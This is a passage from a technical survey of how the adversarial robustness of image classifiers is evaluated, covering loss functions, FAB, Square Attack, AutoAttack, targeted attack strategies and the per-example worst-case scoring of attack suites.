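DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive only when the model is wrong. The denominator also steers the attack toward points where the runner-up is close to the correct class and the third class is far behind, which is where a decision is about to flip.

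Targeted DLR needs a different denominator because the original fails when the target is the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator would then both be z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, so the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient to follow. Using the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator lets the loss change with the image. Targeted DLR therefore needs at least four classes, one more than plain DLR.

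Croce and Hein compared the DLR and margin losses on the 43 models and found DLR safer. The two performed similarly on average, but the margin loss failed badly on a few models. On its worst model, it left robust accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

### When the cross-entropy gradient disappears

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i:

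∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

With logits (5, 3, 2, 0), the correct class has probability 0.84, so its logit gets a weight of −0.16 and the wrong classes share a weight of 0.16. With logits ten times larger, the probability of the correct class is within about two billionths of 1, and all the weights are close to zero. The larger logits also change ten times as much with each pixel, but the gradient is still several million times smaller than before.

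An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But the largest standard 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 0.00000006 away from it, so a correct-class probability close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the term for that class drops out of the gradient.

If the logits are a hundred times larger, the gap between the top two is 200, and exp(−200) is smaller than any positive 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero (underflow). The whole gradient is then zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack's step leaves the input unchanged. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that this happens once the gap exceeds about 17 with 16-bit numbers, 103 with 32-bit numbers and 744 with 64-bit numbers.

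A CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 shows how much this can matter. Yu and Xu found that most of its logit gaps were well above 103 and many were in the thousands, while two other defended models had gaps below 10. The Atzmon model classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD reduced that accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with targeted DLR.

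That comparison changes more than the loss, because the cross-entropy attack ran once and the targeted one ran towards nine classes. Untargeted DLR with five restarts left 44.50%, though, so the loss accounts for most of the difference. Croce and Hein also tested the explanation directly by running plain PGD with cross-entropy on the same model after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits sharply lowered the measured robustness, even though the attack was unchanged.

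An evaluator can avoid the problem by using a loss without exponentials, such as the margin loss or DLR, or by rescaling the logits before computing cross-entropy. Yu and Xu chose rescaling. Their loss, MIFPE ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all the logits by the current gap between the top two and treats that gap as a constant when it computes the gradient:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of ( T · z / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) ), with T = 1

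Both (5, 3, 2, 0) and (50, 30, 20, 0) become (2.5, 1.5, 1, 0). The correct class then has probability 0.60, and the gradient is large enough to guide the attack.

Yu and Xu had picked T = 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value mathematically. They assumed a fixed upper limit on the rounding error and asked which T makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with it. Writing c for T divided by the gap, an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded should maximise

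c · (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class after scaling. If c is too small, the first factor shrinks the gradient. If it is too large, the probability approaches 1 and the second factor does.

The same formula applies to a targeted attack that has already reached its target, with the target in place of the correct class. In the other two cases, an untargeted attack that has succeeded and a targeted attack that has not, a larger T always helps until an exponential underflows. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, therefore sets T at that limit, or at 1 if the limit is below 1. It recalculates T at every iteration.

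For logits (5, 3, 2, 0), the best T is about 1.17, and it raises the quantity above by only 1.6% compared with T = 1. This suggests that the theoretical version should perform much like the original, and it did. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 iterations with each loss and compared the results with AutoAttack scores from RobustBench. Four of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent robust accuracy, are:

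| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon model | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Large adversarially trained model | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

TRADES and MMA training are variants of adversarial training. A single run with T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of the whole suite's result on three of these models, which is impressive for 100 iterations. On the model from MMA training, its estimate was more than 7 points too high, so it can't replace a suite. The simple margin loss did slightly better than T-MIFPE on the Atzmon model, where avoiding exponentials was apparently enough for the attack to work.

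T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any model in the full comparison, and it was slightly worse on the two ImageNet models. Yu and Xu had earlier reported 53.22% for MIFPE on TRADES, lower than either method achieved in 2025. The step size shrinks differently over the run in the two papers, and that seems to matter about as much as the choice of T. The 2025 theory covers targeted attacks, but the experiments tested only untargeted ones.

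Underflow clearly explains the failure on the Atzmon model. The evidence that rounding errors also weaken attacks on ordinary models is less convincing. Yu and Xu repeated their tests on TRADES with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and plain PGD gave almost the same result each time. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller with 64 bits than with 32, so if they were weakening the attack, the extra precision should have strengthened it.

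Dividing the logits by the gap also changes the direction of the gradient, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose an attack has brought the logits to (5, 4.9, 4.5, 0). Ordinary cross-entropy gives the runner-up 60% of the weight on the wrong classes and the third class nearly all the rest. Dividing the logits by the gap of 0.1 raises the runner-up's share to 98%. The attack then concentrates on the class closest to winning, and this could explain much of MIFPE's success on models without large logits.

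### FAB

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack, so the evaluator has to check afterwards whether the change it finds is within the budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal. In a deep network this surface is curved, but close to the current point it is roughly flat, and the gradients show where the flat version lies. FAB estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k as

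distance = |z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖

For an ℓ∞ budget, the norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values, because every pixel can move by the full amount at once. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the Euclidean length.

Suppose a two-pixel image has values (100, 200), and the correct class's logit is 6 higher than class A's and 8 higher than class B's. The gradient of A's logit minus the correct one is (0.5, −1), and for B it is (2, 2). The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary with A is then 6/1.5 = 4, and the distance to the boundary with B is 8/4 = 2. Class B is closer even though its logit is lower, and brightening both pixels by 2 would reach that boundary.

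Each iteration of FAB goes through these steps:

1. It finds the nearest boundary according to the flat approximation.
2. It projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, keeping all pixel values valid.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly too far so that it actually crosses.
4. If the model is now wrong, it records the point and moves 10% of the way back towards the original image.

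The projection of the original image keeps the search near that image. Its weight grows as the current point's distance from the boundary increases relative to the original's, but Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the flat approximation is accurate only near the current point. Moving back after each success lets the attack follow the boundary while getting closer to the original image. At the end, the attack takes three quick steps to search the line between the best point found and the original for a smaller change.

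DeepFool, an earlier attack, uses the same flat approximation but stops at the first error and has no step that keeps it near the original image. Croce and Hein added their changes one at a time on an MNIST model and found that each made the attack stronger.

FAB has no step size to tune, and the scale of the logits doesn't affect it. If every logit is ten times larger, the numerator and denominator of the distance both grow tenfold, so the distance stays the same. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss and without adversarial training. At 8/255, the model's accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step of ε/2. FAB reduced it to 0.3% with its usual settings and without rescaling the logits.

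On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD over 30 combinations of model and budget for each norm, giving each attack 100 restarts. Average robust accuracy was 45.47% under FAB versus 46.07% under PGD for ℓ∞, 35.57% versus 44.94% for ℓ2, and 29.46% versus 49.51% for ℓ1. Part of the large gap in ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes from one MNIST model on which gradient masking badly affects PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so FAB is useful alongside PGD but not uniformly stronger.

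Standard FAB computes a separate gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs a targeted version of FAB that considers the boundary with only one wrong class per run.

FAB also depends on gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests for AutoAttack, it didn't reduce the accuracy of a model whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Accuracy stayed at 79.28%, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

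### Square Attack

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that uses only the scores the model gives to each class. It works by random search. At each step, it proposes a random change, runs the model once, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error, measured by the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

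The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that image networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. On one undefended ImageNet model, the attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model in at least half of the successful attacks.

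After that, each iteration picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, adds +2ε or −2ε to every value inside it. The projection then brings the values back within the budget. Suppose a red value started at 100 and the budget ε is 8. If the value is now 92, adding 16 takes it to 108. If it is already 108, adding 16 takes it to 124 and the projection returns it to 108. Except in pixels that are nearly black or white, every value is therefore always at one end of its allowed range, which is where successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end up.

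The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes large changes first and small corrections later, as Auto-PGD does. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and that share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the side of the square goes from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and finally 4.

Squares work well because most image networks begin with convolutional filters, which respond to small square patches. A change affects a filter most when the change fills the whole patch. If the attack may change 36 pixels and the filter covers a 3-by-3 patch, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a line of 36 pixels contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most complete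 patches.

They also measured how much each choice contributed, using 1,000 images and an ordinary ImageNet model. The full attack needed an average of 73 queries. It needed 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Every version eventually fooled the model on every image, so these choices affected only speed.

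Under ℓ2, all pixels share one budget, ε, so to change a square the attack must reduce the change elsewhere. It picks two windows at random, removes the existing change from one and uses the freed budget for a new pattern in the other, which keeps the total length of the change at ε.

Square Attack is useful in a suite mainly because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 79.6% with one start and 59.8% with 100, while a single run of Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries reduced it to 16.7%.

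Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which puts it at a disadvantage when gradients are useful. Croce and Hein found that it left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with 53.10% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 44.28%. On the nine MNIST models they tested, however, Square Attack was the strongest single attack in AutoAttack on eight and tied with targeted DLR at 0% accuracy on the ninth.

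The result also depends on the query limit. On the model with the abruptly changing output, Croce and Hein raised the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries and used ten restarts, and robust accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a closely related random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Their proof covers only smooth functions with no perturbation budget, and the model may still classify the input correctly at such a point.

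### AutoAttack's default settings

The evaluator supplies the model's logits, the norm and the budget, and the software fixes everything else. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the software's documentation, list these members for the standard version:

| Member | What it tries to change | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct class | 1 | 100 iterations |
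| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Raises one wrong class above the correct one | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Shrinks the change needed to cross one boundary | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Lowers the margin of the correct class | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet they are only 9 of 999, so the suite never targets the other 990, although it counts a misclassification into any of them as a success.

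The attacks that Croce and Hein call "parameter-free" have parameters, but evaluators don't set them. Croce and Hein chose the momentum weight, the 75% threshold, the checkpoints and the sizes of the squares once and kept them for every model. Two evaluators who test the same model should therefore get nearly the same score, and neither can weaken the attack by choosing poor settings.

The name AutoAttack refers to more than one set of attacks. Until August 2020, it used untargeted versions of DLR and FAB, so earlier scores may not be comparable with later ones. AutoAttack+, which takes more compute, runs the untargeted attacks with five restarts each as well as the targeted ones. Another version is meant for defences that behave randomly. In March 2021, Croce and Hein added a version for ℓ1 budgets, with adapted forms of Auto-PGD and Square Attack.

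## Why do evaluators use targeted searches to answer an untargeted question?

AutoAttack reports untargeted robust accuracy, but 18 of its 20 runs on each image target a specific wrong class. It uses targeted runs because an untargeted search tends to commit to whichever wrong class scores highest at its starting point. That class may be unreachable within the allowed perturbation even when another is reachable.

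### How an untargeted search gets stuck

An attack that uses the margin loss raises the highest wrong-class logit relative to the correct one. At any point a single wrong class sets that maximum, so the gradient says nothing about the others. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem with a one-number input and three classes. The following numbers have the same structure as their example. The attack may change the input by any δ between −8 and 8, and the two wrong classes have these margins over the correct one:

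Class A: −1 + 0.1δ

Class B: −1 − 0.2δ

Class A's margin rises with δ but is still −0.2 at δ = 8, so the model classifies the input correctly there. Lowering δ raises class B's margin, which reaches 0.6 at δ = −8 and produces an error. An untargeted search that starts above zero fails because A has the higher margin there, so the search moves up to δ = 8. A search that starts below zero succeeds. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two independent starts succeeds 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for each class, always find the error because the search for B lowers δ from any start. In a harder version by Gowal and colleagues, B has the higher margin in only a small part of the allowed range, and two untargeted runs find an error only 25% of the time.

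Searching one class at a time gives up nothing in principle, because the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

max over δ of max over k ≠ y of [ z_k(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ] = max over k ≠ y of max over δ of [ z_k(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ]

The untargeted problem is equivalent to running one targeted search per wrong class and keeping the best result. If every search found its true maximum, together they would break exactly the images that are not robust, and the measured accuracy would equal robust accuracy. Since any error counts, a search towards class t succeeds as soon as that class's logit, z_t, exceeds the correct class's logit, z_y, even if some third class has the highest logit.

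The per-class problems are also easier to solve. In a linear model, z_t − z_y is a linear function of δ. If the allowed set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), this function has no false peaks, so climbing from any start leads to the maximum. The highest of several linear functions is V-shaped, as in the example, and can have a separate peak on each side. Gowal and colleagues proved that on a linear model with C classes and a convex allowed set, C − 1 targeted runs always find the worst case. The same is true of a deep network that is linear within the allowed set. Untargeted runs with the margin loss or cross-entropy have no such guarantee.

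One experiment ran two untargeted searches on each of a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Among the inputs that some allowed change could cause to be misclassified, the searches succeeded on 96.16%. They never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. In tests with more classes, untargeted search also did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. A robust model leaves few wrong classes reachable, so untargeted search is least reliable on robust models, which are the ones evaluators most want to measure.

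Cross-entropy can also fail because its gradient pushes up all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, so the attack may wander among them without reaching any. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) calls this class drift and studies it in black-box attacks. It proposes running an untargeted attack for a few iterations, then targeting whichever wrong class is ahead for the rest of the attack. On an undefended ImageNet model, this raised the success rate of Square Attack with a cross-entropy loss from 85% to 98%. With the attack's default margin loss, the rate was 98.7% with or without switching to a target.

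Targeting one class keeps the search from drifting, but the search can still fail if that class is the wrong one, so the evaluator has to try several.

### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues turned the idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. It runs PGD with the loss z_t − z_y and uses a new target t at each restart until it has covered every wrong class. When there are too many classes to cover, it targets only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

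To compare it fairly with ordinary PGD, they divided the same number of restarts among the targets. On CIFAR-10, for example, 180 untargeted runs competed with 20 runs towards each of the nine wrong classes. Every run had 1,000 steps. The resulting robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Budget (ℓ∞) | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51 | 44.05 |
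| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21 | 88.43 |

MultiTargeted's gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but they are hard to get in any other way. Extra restarts barely helped the untargeted attack, and on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, one run per target did better than hundreds of untargeted restarts. The comparison probably favours the untargeted attack, because Gowal and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and left MultiTargeted on fixed settings.

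Xie, Wu and colleagues released two adversarially trained ImageNet models, one with their denoising layers and one without. The denoising model looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted with the same amount of computation. The original claim concerned attacks with random targets, so this result doesn't refute it. If the denoising layers left fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach, attacks with random targets would fail more often and untargeted PGD would get stuck more often, even though the model was no harder to fool.

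The reversal on MNIST fits the theory. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients vary within the allowed set and found that the MNIST model was much further from linear than the CIFAR-10 models. A search for a single class then also has local maxima, and many starts on one loss may work better than a few starts on each of nine losses. They tested this on three MNIST models. Untargeted PGD beat MultiTargeted by 0.40 and 0.98 points on the two larger models, while MultiTargeted won by 0.57 points on a smaller one that behaved more linearly. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted roughly matched untargeted PGD on the larger models.

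### Targeted and untargeted attacks in AutoAttack

When Croce and Hein chose the members of AutoAttack, they compared targeted and untargeted versions of two attacks, FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. They ran the targeted versions against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits and the untargeted versions with five random restarts.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version for 35 of 36 models. The median difference was about 2.5 points, but it was more than 5 points on seven models and 12.48 points on one, where accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The exception was the model whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, which makes gradients a poor guide towards any class. Targeted FAB was stronger than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, by up to 4.71 points.

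Untargeted Auto-PGD, however, beat its targeted version on six of the nine MNIST models, and untargeted FAB beat its targeted version on eight. Croce and Hein still used the targeted versions because the suite also includes Square Attack, which is stronger than either attack on MNIST, so the choice weakens the suite little there. They left the cross-entropy attack untargeted, partly because it worked best that way against randomised defences.

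The Auto-PGD comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because the targeted attack ran for 900 iterations (100 for each of nine targets) and the untargeted attack ran for 500 (100 for each of five restarts). Some of the gain may come from the extra computation. When Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same, much larger amount of computation, they found gaps of 0.46 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence and 0.63 on TRADES, compared with 1.75 and 0.94 in Croce and Hein's test. The losses and step rules also differed, so these figures are only a rough guide. But 80% more iterations are unlikely to explain gaps of 11 or 12 points, given how little untargeted PGD gained from restarts.

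For FAB, by contrast, the untargeted version needs more gradients. It computes one for every class at every iteration, so five restarts of 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 take 5,000 gradients. The targeted version computes only one per iteration, so 100 iterations for each of nine targets take 900. The targeted version still did better in most of the comparisons.

On ImageNet, a single untargeted run would need 100,000 gradients and would have to hold a thousand image-sized gradients in memory at once. Nine targeted runs still need only 900, because the number of gradients depends on the number of targets, not the number of classes. Croce and Hein couldn't run untargeted FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

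### Which classes to target

When evaluators target only 9 of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100, or 9 of the 999 on ImageNet, the guarantee for linear models no longer applies and the result depends on how they pick the targets.

A badly chosen target class can make an attack less successful than leaving it untargeted. When Tariolle and Yger aimed black-box attacks on an undefended model at a random wrong class, the success rate of Square Attack with cross-entropy fell from 81% to 53%, and that of SimBA, a simpler attack, fell from 43% to 14%. Aiming at the class that ranked second on the unaltered image raised the rates to 96% and 79%. On two adversarially trained models, tested with 50 images each, targeting made no significant difference, even when the target was the class that the untargeted attack would reach. For most of those images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations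 or never did.

Ranking the classes by their logits, as AutoAttack does, takes no extra computation and works well. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, tried the wrong classes in order of probability and stopped at the first success. On CIFAR-100, targeting only the three most probable wrong classes achieved 99.49% of the success of targeting all 99, in 3.11% of the time. The attack succeeded on about three in four images, so the missing half a percent amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of robust accuracy. The time saved is worth that error for someone who tests a model after every round of training, but the error is noticeable in a leaderboard score.

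The same paper compares ways of scaling the targeted loss. With 20 steps of PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the plain difference z_t − z_y broke 5,219 images and targeted DLR broke 5,078. The plain difference also broke all but two of the images that DLR broke. This comparison used one adversarially trained model, and DLR's advantage is that it avoids bad failures on unusual models.

The wrong class with the highest logit is not always the nearest one. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, therefore rank the targets by the distance estimate that FAB uses, ( z_y − z_k ) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖. FAB recomputes this estimate at every iteration, but MALT computes it once, on the unaltered image, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT then runs Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss towards the nine classes that seem nearest. Melamed and colleagues proved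 that, for a linear model, the top-ranked class is the one that the smallest ℓ2 change can reach. Their experiments used ℓ∞ budgets, which the proof doesn't cover.

MALT stands for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting". A deep network is far from linear over long distances, but the ranking only has to hold over the short distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved that some two-layer networks are almost linear at this scale in directions perpendicular to the subspace that contains the training data. They also found that a linear approximation at the original image tracked the logits of leading defended models fairly well during an attack. The fit was visibly worse on an image that AutoAttack had failed to break, which is the kind of image where better targeting matters.

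On four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and usually a few more. It succeeded on one ImageNet image by targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit, and on another by targeting the 52nd. AutoAttack would not have tried either class. Considering all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 did not change the score on the one model tested. Replacing Auto-PGD with targeted FAB made the attack weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 60.64% instead of 59.84%.

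MALT lowered robust accuracy only slightly, by at most 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.06 on ImageNet. RobustBench now credits it with lowering two CIFAR-100 scores, from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77% (Melamed and colleagues report 38.79%). The test set has 10,000 images, so MALT broke one more image for the first model and six more for the second. Random variation between runs could produce differences this small, so Melamed and colleagues counted only the additional CIFAR-100 images that MALT broke by targeting classes outside the usual nine.

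The saving in time is much larger. If no attack succeeds early, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the model for each image, and AutoAttack needs 9,727. On the same hardware, MALT was about 5 times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, where early attacks succeed on more images and those images skip the rest of the suite.

The ranking itself adds 100 passes. MALT is faster because it leaves out the other three attacks, including the 5,000 queries of Square Attack. On the adversarially trained models that Melamed and colleagues tested, those attacks found nothing that Auto-PGD with well-chosen targets had missed. On a model with masked gradients, they might find many adversarial examples that Auto-PGD misses, and MALT's distance estimate relies on the same gradients. The ranking is therefore a safe improvement to a suite, but running MALT alone is reasonable only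 if the evaluator already trusts the model's gradients.

An evaluator with a targeted goal has a different reason to choose targets carefully, which is to make targeted success rates comparable across models. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to measure how similar the classes are in meaning, then building a fixed table of targets from the results, so that every model is tested on the same targets. Because the table doesn't depend on the model, it doesn't show which decision boundaries are close, and a search for any error needs that information most.

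### How much targeted search still adds

Better untargeted losses have closed much of the gap that Croce and Hein found. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the margin between probabilities instead of logits, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the probability of the leading wrong class. The gradient of this loss is a mixture:

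∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The term weighted by p_y is ordinary cross-entropy, which raises all the wrong classes. The term weighted by p_max is a targeted loss towards the most probable wrong class. While the model is confident in the correct class, cross-entropy dominates and the attack pushes towards several wrong classes. As the probability of the leading wrong class approaches that of the correct class, the weights become equal and the sum becomes the gradient of the plain margin between the two classes.

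An attack using this loss alternates between parts of the margin before optimising the whole, following the procedure in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020). On each of 29 leading RobustBench models, a single untargeted run of 100 steps came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's score in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. For models like these, a good estimate no longer requires targeting each class separately.

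A targeted search still finds errors that the untargeted run misses. Xie, Zheng and colleagues paired their attack with each of 16 others on ten CIFAR-10 models, and the best partner on every model was a version of Auto-PGD that targeted nine classes. Adding it lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.52 points. The targeted attack also had nine times as many steps as most of the others, so the test shows that it is useful but not that it is the best use of the computation. Robust accuracy under the pair was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than under AutoAttack on all 29 models, and the pair took a quarter of the time.

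MultiTargeted also finds a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, even on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested its models with both attacks, as did some later papers. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks lists eleven models whose best known score comes from this combination. Adding MultiTargeted lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, with the largest drop from 58.63% to 58.50%. Since there were no new classes to target, the extra errors (at most 13 images per model) must come from targeting the same nine classes differently or searching for longer.

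## How are several attacks combined, and which are worth their cost?

A suite combines its attacks by taking the per-example worst case, which means an image counts as broken if any attack makes the model misclassify it. A new attack can therefore lower a score by breaking a few images that the others missed, as MultiTargeted did with scores that AutoAttack had already produced.

### The per-example worst case

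Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack j, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy under attack j alone is the average of sᵢⱼ over the N images. The suite's score is

Acc(suite) = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

For each image i, the minimum over all the attacks is no larger than the value for any attack k, so minⱼ sᵢⱼ ≤ sᵢₖ. Averaging both sides over the images gives Acc(suite) ≤ Acc(k). This holds for every k, so the suite's score is no higher than the lowest score of any single attack in it. Like any attack's score, the suite's score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, so adding an attack either leaves the estimate unchanged or moves it closer to the true value.

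A suite scores the same as its best attack only if that attack breaks every image the others break. Two attacks that each break half the images leave 50% accuracy if they break the same half and 0% if they break opposite halves. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to record each attack's result on each image.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang that classifies 91.51% of unaltered images correctly. The four members of AutoAttack left it with these accuracies:

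| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 56.64% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 35.93% |
| Targeted FAB | 35.41% |
| Square Attack | 61.30% |
| Average of the four | 47.3% |
| Per-example worst case | 34.22% |

FAB was the strongest single attack, but the suite's score was 1.19 points lower because, out of 10,000 test images, the other three attacks broke 119 that FAB had missed. The average is 13 points above the suite's score and 12 points above FAB's score of 35.41%, which is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

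Pooling usually gains less than this. On 13 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked at 8/255, the suite beat its best single attack by at most 0.03 points. The five largest gains, between 0.65 and 2.17 points, were on models whose original papers had overstated robustness by at least 23 points.

### Why averages mislead

A real attacker can pick whichever attack works, whereas an average over attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects to averaging for this reason. The paper that introduced DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average accuracy across attacks. This put a defence called NAT first on CIFAR-10, although stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training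 under every norm.

DEEPSEC also averaged over different norms. According to Carlini, a score of 60% would then mean that the attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (50% ℓ∞, 45% ℓ2, 5% ℓ0) and then randomly picking an attack for that norm, which no attacker would do.

A 2017 NeurIPS competition shows how far average and worst-case scores can diverge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence on 5,000 secret images. The attackers could not see or query the defences, and the ℓ∞ budget varied from 4/255 to 16/255. The organisers ranked defences by average accuracy over all attacks, and afterwards computed each defence's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

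| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |

The defence in 24th place had the highest worst-case score of all 107 submissions. Judging by the published totals, 145 attacks counted towards the average, so an attack that fooled a defence on every image would have lowered that defence's average by only 0.7 points. Many of the 145 were targeted attacks, and the best of those reached its target only 40% of the time, so they mostly raised the averages.

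The organisers' worst-case score is a defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack. Counting an image as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under every attack would have given the same score or a lower one. White-box attackers, who could have designed attacks for each defence, would probably have reduced accuracy further.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report all three kinds of score for five versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used 110 attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.024, pairing each of 22 loss functions with one white-box attack and four attacks that transfer from other models.

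| Defence | Unaltered images | Average over attacks | Best single attack | Per-example worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.8% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
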